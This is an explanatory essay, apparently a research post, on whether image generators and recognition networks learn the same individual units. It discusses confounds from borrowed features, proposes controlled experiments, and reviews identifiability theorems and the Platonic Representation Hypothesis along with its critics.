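Several results remain after these exclusions. Every concept in the cat and horse dictionaries has a partner in all five recognition networks, so ignoring ResNet50 and CLIP removes none of them. The experiment that turned dogs into cats with the same pose also remains, because its generator was a StyleGAN2 trained on cats. The tree and door experiments remain too, because they used Progressive GANs.

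Features borrowed from EfficientNet and DeiT can't explain the units in Progressive GANs and StyleGAN2, which were trained without them. The borrowed features may add matches or make them closer, but matches can exist without them.

Most of the numbers, however, come from models outside the clean pairs. The inversion test depends on StyleGAN-XL, and the scaling law and the rise in interpretability with size depend on pMF, SANA-Sprint and Flux.2 Klein. The evidence for the clean pairs consists of dictionaries and selected pictures, with no count of matches against a chance baseline.

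The clean generators are also all GANs, which learned through a discriminator. The diffusion models had no ordinary discriminator, but probably all had borrowed features. So every generator that researchers have matched so far seems to have learned with help from a recognition network.

### A controlled test

An existing version of pMF is trained with squared error alone, without a discriminator or a perceptual loss. Its images are worse, but at a Fréchet distance of 9.56 most objects are still recognisable. Matching its units with an encoder's would be an easy first test.

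In a fuller experiment, researchers would train several versions of pMF on one half of ImageNet, varying whether each used the perceptual loss and class labels. They would also train encoders of the same size on each half: a classifier, a DINO model and a masked autoencoder, each with two random seeds. Comparing the number of matches between versions that differ in only one respect would show the effect of the features borrowed through the perceptual loss, the labels or the shared photographs. Testing the effect of framing would require a different image collection, because both halves of ImageNet have the same style of photograph.

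The pairs of encoders that differ only in their seed are needed to show how many matches to expect when the objective is the same. Suppose two such encoders share 3,000 units, a DINO model and a masked autoencoder share 2,000, and a DINO model and the unaided generator share 1,900. Learning to generate would then matter little more than switching from one recognition method to another. If the DINO model and the generator shared only 200 units, the objective would matter a great deal, and most of the matches in the published studies would need another explanation.

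Image quality would complicate the comparison, because removing the perceptual loss makes the images worse, and an encoder may respond oddly to bad images. One remedy is to stop training early for the version with the perceptual loss, when its images are as bad as the other version's. Another is to give both versions the same slightly noisy photographs, which pMF can process in addition to pure noise, and run the encoder on the clean originals.

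*Back to Basics* offers a way to test the opposite change. It describes a diffusion model that works directly on pixels with no extra loss and, in a side experiment, attaches a small classifier to one of its early layers. The layers before the classifier don't receive the class label, so any information they have about the class must come from the noisy image. Training the network to classify and denoise together improved the generated images, without any pretrained network. If recognition produces the shared units, the version with the classifier should have more of them than the original.

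Nobody seems to have run these tests on units. The closest experiment is in *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning*, where Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the outside help from a diffusion transformer one piece at a time. After each change, they retrained the model and used a linear probe to test how well its features identified the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

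| Change, added to all the previous ones | Probe accuracy | Fréchet distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 11.6 |
| No class labels | 62.5% | 30.9 |
| No perceptual loss in the autoencoder | 58.4% | 54.3 |
| No adversarial loss in the autoencoder | 59.0% | 75.6 |
| Less time spent on very noisy images | 63.4% | 93.2 |

(Their text gives slightly different figures for the second row, 62.1% and 34.2.)

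Removing the class labels made the features better for recognition. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that a model given the class label has less need to infer the class. Training the generator with labels may therefore reduce the number of shared units, whereas the usual worry is that it increases the number.

The perceptual loss affects the diffusion model's features, even though it acts only on the autoencoder, which shrinks each image 48-fold before the diffusion model receives it. The loss comes from a VGG network trained on ImageNet's labels, and removing it lowered the diffusion model's score by 4.1 percentage points. This makes the autoencoders of SANA-Sprint and Flux.2 Klein a more plausible source of recognition features.

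But accuracy was still 59.0% without labels, a perceptual loss or a discriminator, compared with 0.1% from guessing. Most of the probe's accuracy came from the model learning to remove noise from photographs. Chen, Liu and colleagues also replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a fixed linear compression of each patch without a neural network, and the features were at least as good.

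A linear probe can use any direction in a layer, so these results don't show how many single units the model would share with an encoder. But they raise doubt about whether the shared units are connected to generation, because the last model in the table has the best features and generates by far the worst images. Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion models learn useful features mainly from removing noise, and that a single noise level is enough for a decent result, although such a model could hardly generate images from scratch. Matching units at each stage of this series would show whether the number of shared units varies with image quality or probe accuracy.

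## Why different objectives might lead to the same features

Labels, borrowed features and shared photographs can't explain every match. StyleGAN2 has units in common with encoders that trained without labels and on a different collection of pictures. The usual explanation is a common cause: the networks learn from pictures of the same world, and the features come from that world. The argument needs three premises:

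1. Images consist of a few recurring factors, such as trees, faces, edges and the direction of the light.
2. Any demanding objective requires a network to represent these factors.
3. Networks give the important factors units of their own.

If all of this is true, a generator and a classifier should learn some of the same units, even when trained with different losses. *Rosetta Neurons* similarly attributes the matches it finds to concepts and structures "inherently embedded in the natural world".

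### How many factors are there?

The premise about factors is true by construction for computer-rendered test images, because a program chooses an object's shape, size and position and then draws it. Nobody has a list of factors like this for photographs. A picture of a tree also contains bark, leaves and gaps of sky, and it isn't obvious where to stop dividing it up.

It's also doubtful that there are only a few factors. If photographs contained only a few hundred, the number of shared units should level off once networks had room for them all. In the scaling study by Dravid and colleagues, the number was still rising at about 600,000 units per network, though some of the rise could come from several units responding to the same factor. Their capacity model assumes that a network always has more features than units and that importance falls off steeply. It is therefore more plausible that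 images contain a great many factors, a few of which matter much more than the rest.

But importance depends on the objective, so the argument works only if generating and recognising images make the same factors important.

### What a classifier may ignore

A network that has learned $p(x\mid y)$ needs at least the factors that an ideal classifier needs, because Bayes' rule derives the classifier's answer from it:

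$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')\,p(y')}$$

The reverse isn't true. If a factor multiplies $p(x\mid y)$ by the same amount for every label, it cancels out of the fraction.

Suppose a classifier has to separate pictures of ski resorts from an equal number of pictures of beaches. Snow appears in 90% of the ski resort pictures and 10% of the beach pictures. Clouds appear in 30% of both, independently of the snow.

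| Picture | Share of ski resorts | Share of beaches | Probability of "ski resort" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, cloudy | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| Snow, clear | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.9 |
| No snow, cloudy | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.1 |
| No snow, clear | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.1 |

The last column depends only on the snow. A classifier that ignores clouds can reach an average loss of 0.33, and using information about the clouds would not lower it. If the generator's loss is $-\log p(x)$, a generator that never draws clouds has infinite loss because it gives zero probability to 30% of its training pictures. If it draws clouds half the time, it loses an extra 0.08 per picture, so training still moves the share of pictures with clouds towards 30%. Some part of the generator must determine whether a picture has clouds, although that part needn't be a single unit.

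A classifier with more labels can discard less information about the image. If it also has to predict whether people in the picture are carrying umbrellas, it needs information about the clouds. The premise that any demanding objective requires the factors is therefore more plausible for a classifier that distinguishes 365 types of scene than for one that distinguishes two.

### The density inside a classifier

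The two objectives are closer than they look in one respect. A classifier computes a score $f(x)[y]$ for each label, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)[y]}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)[y']}}$$

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, point out that the same scores also define a density over images:

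$$p(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_y e^{f(x)[y]}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the total probability 1. It is too hard to compute, so the density is unnormalised, and we can use it to find how probable one image is relative to another but not how probable either is.

Ordinary training doesn't teach the classifier a sensible density, though. If a picture has a score of 2 for "ski resort" and 0 for "beach", the probability of "ski resort" is 88%. Scores of 7 and 5 also give 88%, but the density is $e^5$, or about 148, times higher. The classification loss depends only on the 88%. "Secretly" is therefore a slight overstatement, because an ordinary classifier's scores can define a density, but training doesn't make that density match the data.

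Grathwohl and colleagues gave a reason to expect shared features by training one network both to model images and to classify them, with the objective $\log p(x)+\log p(y\mid x)$. To train the first term, they started from noise, repeatedly changed the pixels to make the image more probable, and then adjusted the network to raise the probability of photographs relative to the resulting images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the network classified 92.9% correctly, compared with 93.6% for the same architecture trained only to classify. Its generated images had a Fréchet distance of 38.4, worse than the 25.5 of a GAN from the same period.

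One set of features can thus support both recognition and generation with little loss of recognition accuracy. This makes the common-cause argument more believable, but it doesn't show that two networks trained separately would learn those features. Grathwohl and colleagues also mention earlier work in which classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks could generate convincing images. Those classifiers had no generative loss, so some kinds of recognition training evidently produce much of what a generator needs.

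### What a generator may leave out

In practice, GANs can neglect parts of the data too. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) uses a segmentation network to compare how much of the picture each type of object covers in training photographs and in generated images. People, cars and fences cover less of the generated church images than of the real ones. Where the generator neglects an object, it leaves it out entirely rather than drawing it distorted or blurry.

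The reason is partly the way GAN training penalises mistakes. If $p$ is the distribution of photographs and $q$ that of generated images, the loss $-\log q(x)$, averaged over photographs, punishes a generator without limit for never drawing something that exists. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) explains that GANs may behave more as if they minimised the reverse divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

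This average covers only images that the generator produces. In the example above, a generator that produces no clouds but gets everything else right has a reverse divergence of $\log(1/0.7)$, or about 0.36. The penalty for leaving out clouds is therefore fairly small, and a discriminator of limited size may not detect the omission.

Diffusion models have less freedom to do this, because their loss includes an error for every training photograph. So the premise that the objective requires a model to represent the important factors is weakest for classifiers with few labels and for GANs. For a GAN, the premise should hold better for a church's towers than for the people standing in front of the church.

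### When can a network recover the factors?

Identifiability theory concerns when minimising a loss guarantees that a network recovers the factors that generated its data. Let $z$ be the list of true factors, $g$ the process that turns them into an image $x=g(z)$, and $f$ the encoder. Different values of $z$ must give different images, since otherwise no encoder could tell them apart.

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, prove such a result for contrastive learning, which pulls together the encodings of two views of one picture and pushes apart those of different pictures. They assume that the factor vectors are spread evenly over a sphere, and that two views of a picture have nearby factor vectors, with the same spread in every direction. They also assume that the encoder reaches the lowest possible loss with an unlimited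 number of other pictures to compare against. It then satisfies

$$f(g(z))=c\,Qz$$

where $c$ is a constant and $Q$ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. In outline, the loss is lowest when the encoder predicts the distribution of a picture's second view exactly. To do that, it has to preserve the inner products between factor vectors, and only rotations and reflections of a sphere preserve them all.

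So the encoder recovers every factor, but each coordinate of its output could be a mixture of several, such as tree, window and sunlight. Similarly, the layers of the two networks discussed earlier matched perfectly although no two of their units did.

Zimmermann and colleagues do find a special case in which the encoder recovers single factors, apart from their order and sign, but it requires a measure of distance that changes under rotation. Suppose the distance between two views is the sum of the absolute changes in the individual factors, so a change of 1 in one factor has length 1. If the encoder rotates that change by 45 degrees, it becomes a change of 0.71 in each of two coordinates, and the length becomes 1.41. The rotation changes the distance, so the loss can rule out the rotated encoder. Ordinary contrastive encoders compare inner products, which rotation doesn't change, so only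 the weaker result applies to them.

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for classifiers trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. The proof assumes that each class has a central factor vector, that the pictures in a class scatter around it, and that there are enough classes with sufficiently spread-out centres. At the lowest loss, the classifier's features are then a linear function of the true factors, so each feature may again mix several factors.

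The theorem's assumption about the class centres rules out the example of the ski resorts, where the classifier could ignore clouds. If two classes are equally cloudy, their centres don't differ in the direction of cloudiness, so they aren't spread out enough. In effect, the theorem assumes that every factor helps to predict some label, which is part of what the common-cause argument was supposed to establish.

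The simulations also work best with few factors. With 100 classes and 5 factors, a linear map from the classifier's features explained 99.8% of the variation in the true factors. With 20 factors, this fell to 82.1%, and photographs presumably have far more than 20. It was only 65.5% with 5 factors when the pictures were packed tightly around their class centres.

Real classifiers may nevertheless keep more than they need. Reizinger and colleagues trained a network to recognise the category of an object in Shapes 3D, a set of rendered scenes. A linear map predicted the object's size from the features with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.21 from the raw pixels. Since the dataset contains every combination of its factors, size is of no use for predicting the category. The classifier was free to drop it and didn't. (An untrained network might also make size easier to read than pixels do,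 and this test doesn't include one.)

### What theory offers for generators

These theorems don't cover GANs or diffusion models. Zimmermann and colleagues cite related results for variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and regenerate images, and for some energy-based models.

The GAN objective doesn't determine which coordinate of the noise, if any, controls trees. If the noise $z$ comes from a normal distribution with equal spread in all directions, its rotation $Qz$ has the same distribution. The generators $G(z)$ and $G(Qz)$ therefore produce the same images equally often, and the objective scores them equally. A diffusion model's loss does determine the ideal velocity for every noisy image, but many different sets of hidden layers could compute the same velocities.

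The simplest network that learns to reproduce its input is a linear autoencoder, which computes $\hat x=WEx$. For any invertible matrix $V$, replacing $E$ with $VE$ and $W$ with $WV^{-1}$ leaves the output, and therefore the reconstruction loss, unchanged. Shi and colleagues trained many such networks. Without regularisation, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite amount of data agreed on distances or on nearest neighbours. With weight decay, a small penalty on large weights, agreement was reliable from about 4,000 examples. Agreement between runs therefore depended on weight decay, which has nothing to do with reconstruction, and runs that agreed did so only up to a rotation.

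Shi and colleagues also asked what happens when two objectives learn from the same relation between images. In a simplified world with a finite number of images, they compared InfoNCE, the loss in the theorem by Zimmermann and colleagues, with another contrastive loss. If InfoNCE learns a similarity $K$ between two images, the other loss learns

$$e^{(K-1)/t}$$

where $t$ is a constant. For $t=0.5$, similarities of 1, 0.5 and 0 become 1, 0.37 and 0.14. The order is the same but the spacing isn't. With $2^{34}$ examples, about 17 billion, 94 of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the order of all distances among eight test images, while the distances themselves stayed different however much data they had.

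Here, different objectives lead to the same structure in a different form. However, both objectives are contrastive, and several of the predictions failed in ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-5m, a large collection of small synthetic images. None of the theorems above covers the cleanest pairs of models, StyleGAN2 with DINO and StyleGAN2 with the masked autoencoder.

### Why single units?

Most of the theorems identify factors only up to a rotation, so they can't explain why a factor would have its own unit. Yet rotating the representation in AlexNet's last convolutional layer destroyed most of the matches between its units and human concepts, so the original units there match concepts better than the rotated ones do.

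A likely reason is that networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. In many convolutional networks, this function replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a layer has to pass on two features, $a$ and $b$, that are never negative. If each has its own unit, both pass through unchanged. If the units are rotated versions, $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$, then the input $a=1$, $b=1$ gives 1.41 and 0. The input $a=0$, $b=2$ gives 1.41 and −1.41, but the function turns the second value into 0, so later layers receive the same values for both inputs. Adding a constant to the second unit could prevent this loss, but it isn't necessary when each feature has its own unit.

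This would also fit the lack of selective coordinates in DINOv2's summary vectors, because the network doesn't apply such a function to them. Dravid and colleagues found their matches in MLP units, where the network does apply one. The explanation is plausible but unproven. The capacity model doesn't replace it, because that model assumes that isolating a feature in a unit is worthwhile.

Some factors can't be represented by a single unit. An object's orientation, for example, returns to its starting point after a full turn, so no single number can represent it without a jump somewhere. A network needs at least two coordinates, much as a compass direction needs a north–south and an east–west component. Reizinger and colleagues left orientation out of their tests on rendered images for this sort of reason.

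### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) extends the common cause to all large networks. It proposes that networks with different objectives, data and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name compares pictures and sentences to the shadows seen by the prisoners in Plato's cave, who cannot see the things outside that cast them.

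Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models to converge on similar representations. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. They count a masked autoencoder as learning many tasks, because each random choice of hidden patches is a new task. Second, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if one exists. Third, deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which should keep a large network from finding a needlessly complex one.

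Their mathematical argument is about contrastive learners that judge whether two observations occurred close together. The ideal encoder for this task satisfies

$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+\text{constant}$$

Suppose trees and churches each make up 10% of observations, so that by chance 1% of pairs of nearby observations would be a tree followed by a church. If the actual figure is 2%, the logarithm is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Now suppose every event in the world produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share a picture or a sentence. The frequencies are then the same in pictures and text, so both encoders learn the same inner products.

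Rotating a representation preserves its inner products, so even this ideal representation has no preferred units. The hypothesis therefore can't explain shared units on its own, although Huh and colleagues cite Rosetta Neurons as evidence for convergence.

Huh and colleagues' evidence comes from comparing whole layers, not individual units. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks represented photographs more similarly. Better language models were also more similar to vision models, measured by how much the nearest neighbours of a picture and its caption overlapped. But the overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

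"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also lists several limits to its argument. Images and text don't correspond one to one, since a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech" has no obvious picture. Models may be similar because the researchers who build them share tastes and hardware. The argument also applies only to systems that have to do many tasks well, and narrow ones may use shortcuts. The cleanest evidence for shared units comes from a StyleGAN2 trained only on cats, which is a narrow system, so the hypothesis makes no clear prediction about it.

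### Critics and revisions

The main dispute is about comparisons between pictures and text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that wider networks get higher similarity scores by chance, and that deeper ones do too if a researcher reports only the best-matching pair of layers. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairing of pictures and captions and measuring how much similarity remained. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the quality of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are close together, but not on the distances, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

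Shi and colleagues disagree with part of this. They found that correcting the best-matching pair of layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, although the corrected trend kept its sign at fixed layers. It is therefore still unclear whether distances converge.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared nearest neighbours on a much larger scale. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours with 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, but only 0.8% with a gallery of 15 million. The overlap fell partly because a larger collection tests finer distinctions, but pairs of models with the same kind of input still had an overlap of 35–62% on similarly large collections. Koepke and colleagues conclude that pictures and text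 share a coarse structure, such as broad categories, but differ in how their details are organised.

For image generators and encoders, the second half of that result matters more. Alexei Efros co-wrote both this critique and the two Rosetta Neuron studies, and the positions are consistent because vision models can agree closely with each other even if they don't agree with language models. But the vision models in this test were encoders, so we can't infer from it whether a generator would agree as well.

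Other critics dispute what representations are supposed to converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a statistical model of reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that they converge towards the structure of language instead. That account has difficulty explaining shared units for contours and shading, especially in networks trained without language. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation, since larger models offer more chances for it.

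Whole layers can get a high similarity score from architecture alone. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Matching single units seems to be a safer test, because untrained networks had very few matches in the scaling study.

Some newer evidence is causal. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction in a hidden layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some words, approximately maps these directions from one model to another, even for words not used in the fitting. Adding a word's rotated direction from a text-only model to part of the image in a vision–language model makes that model report a different object there. This is better evidence than a similarity score, but the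 models again match after a rotation rather than unit by unit.

### Different behaviour

Generators and classifiers make different mistakes, which is some evidence that they have not converged on the same representation. A diffusion model can classify a picture if one adds noise to it, has the model remove the noise under each possible label, and picks the label that gives the smallest error. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports that such classifiers rely on shape about as much as people do. They tend to label a cat-shaped object with the texture of an elephant as a cat. No discriminative model had shown a shape bias this strong at the time.

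The likely cause is the training noise, which hides fine texture before it hides an object's outline. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* presents diffusion-style training as a crucial factor, because it makes models emphasise coarse structure. If so, a recognition network trained on noisy pictures might acquire some of the same bias without learning to generate anything, and the difference between generative and recognition models would have less to do with generation than it first seems.

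The blond-hair experiment suggested that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts, but later results are mixed. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compares diffusion classifiers with an OpenCLIP model that has the same text encoder. The diffusion classifiers were less biased in attribute binding, which means assigning a property such as colour to the right object. However, they were considerably more prone to shortcuts involving the size and order of objects, and they depended more on the background. Two generations of Stable Diffusion showed broadly the same pattern.

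Bayes' rule makes the background result less surprising. A generative classifier compares values of $p(x\mid y)$ for the whole picture, including the background. If nearly all the training photographs of cows show grass, sand behind a cow makes the picture less probable under the label "cow", which counts against the correct answer. Accounting for the whole picture discourages some shortcuts, but it also lets irrelevant parts of the picture affect the classification.

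This doesn't rule out shared units, because two networks could both have a unit for grass and give it different weight in their answers. But it does count against the stronger idea that the objective stops mattering once networks are good enough.

### Do the concepts belong to the world?

Human labels can't be the only source of the shared units, because some matches are between networks trained without labels, and others involve features such as shading, which ImageNet's labels don't describe.

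Human labels can themselves reflect regularities in the world. People presumably have a word for trees because trees are common, look alike in important ways and stand out from their surroundings, which are also reasons for a network to represent them. When a unit learned without labels overlaps with what people call a tree, the simplest explanation is that the word and the unit correspond to the same regularity in the pictures. People may also have contributed to that regularity by choosing what to photograph and how to frame it.

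A similar idea in AI alignment research is the natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by John Wentworth. It proposes that many kinds of learner, including humans and AI systems, will settle on the same high-level concepts because of the structure of the world. If this is true of visual concepts, generative and discriminative models should share units. But the learners in these studies are all neural networks trained by gradient descent, mostly on photographs taken by people, and they are a small sample of the learners the hypothesis covers. The hypothesis would also need to explain why most units in these networks have no match.
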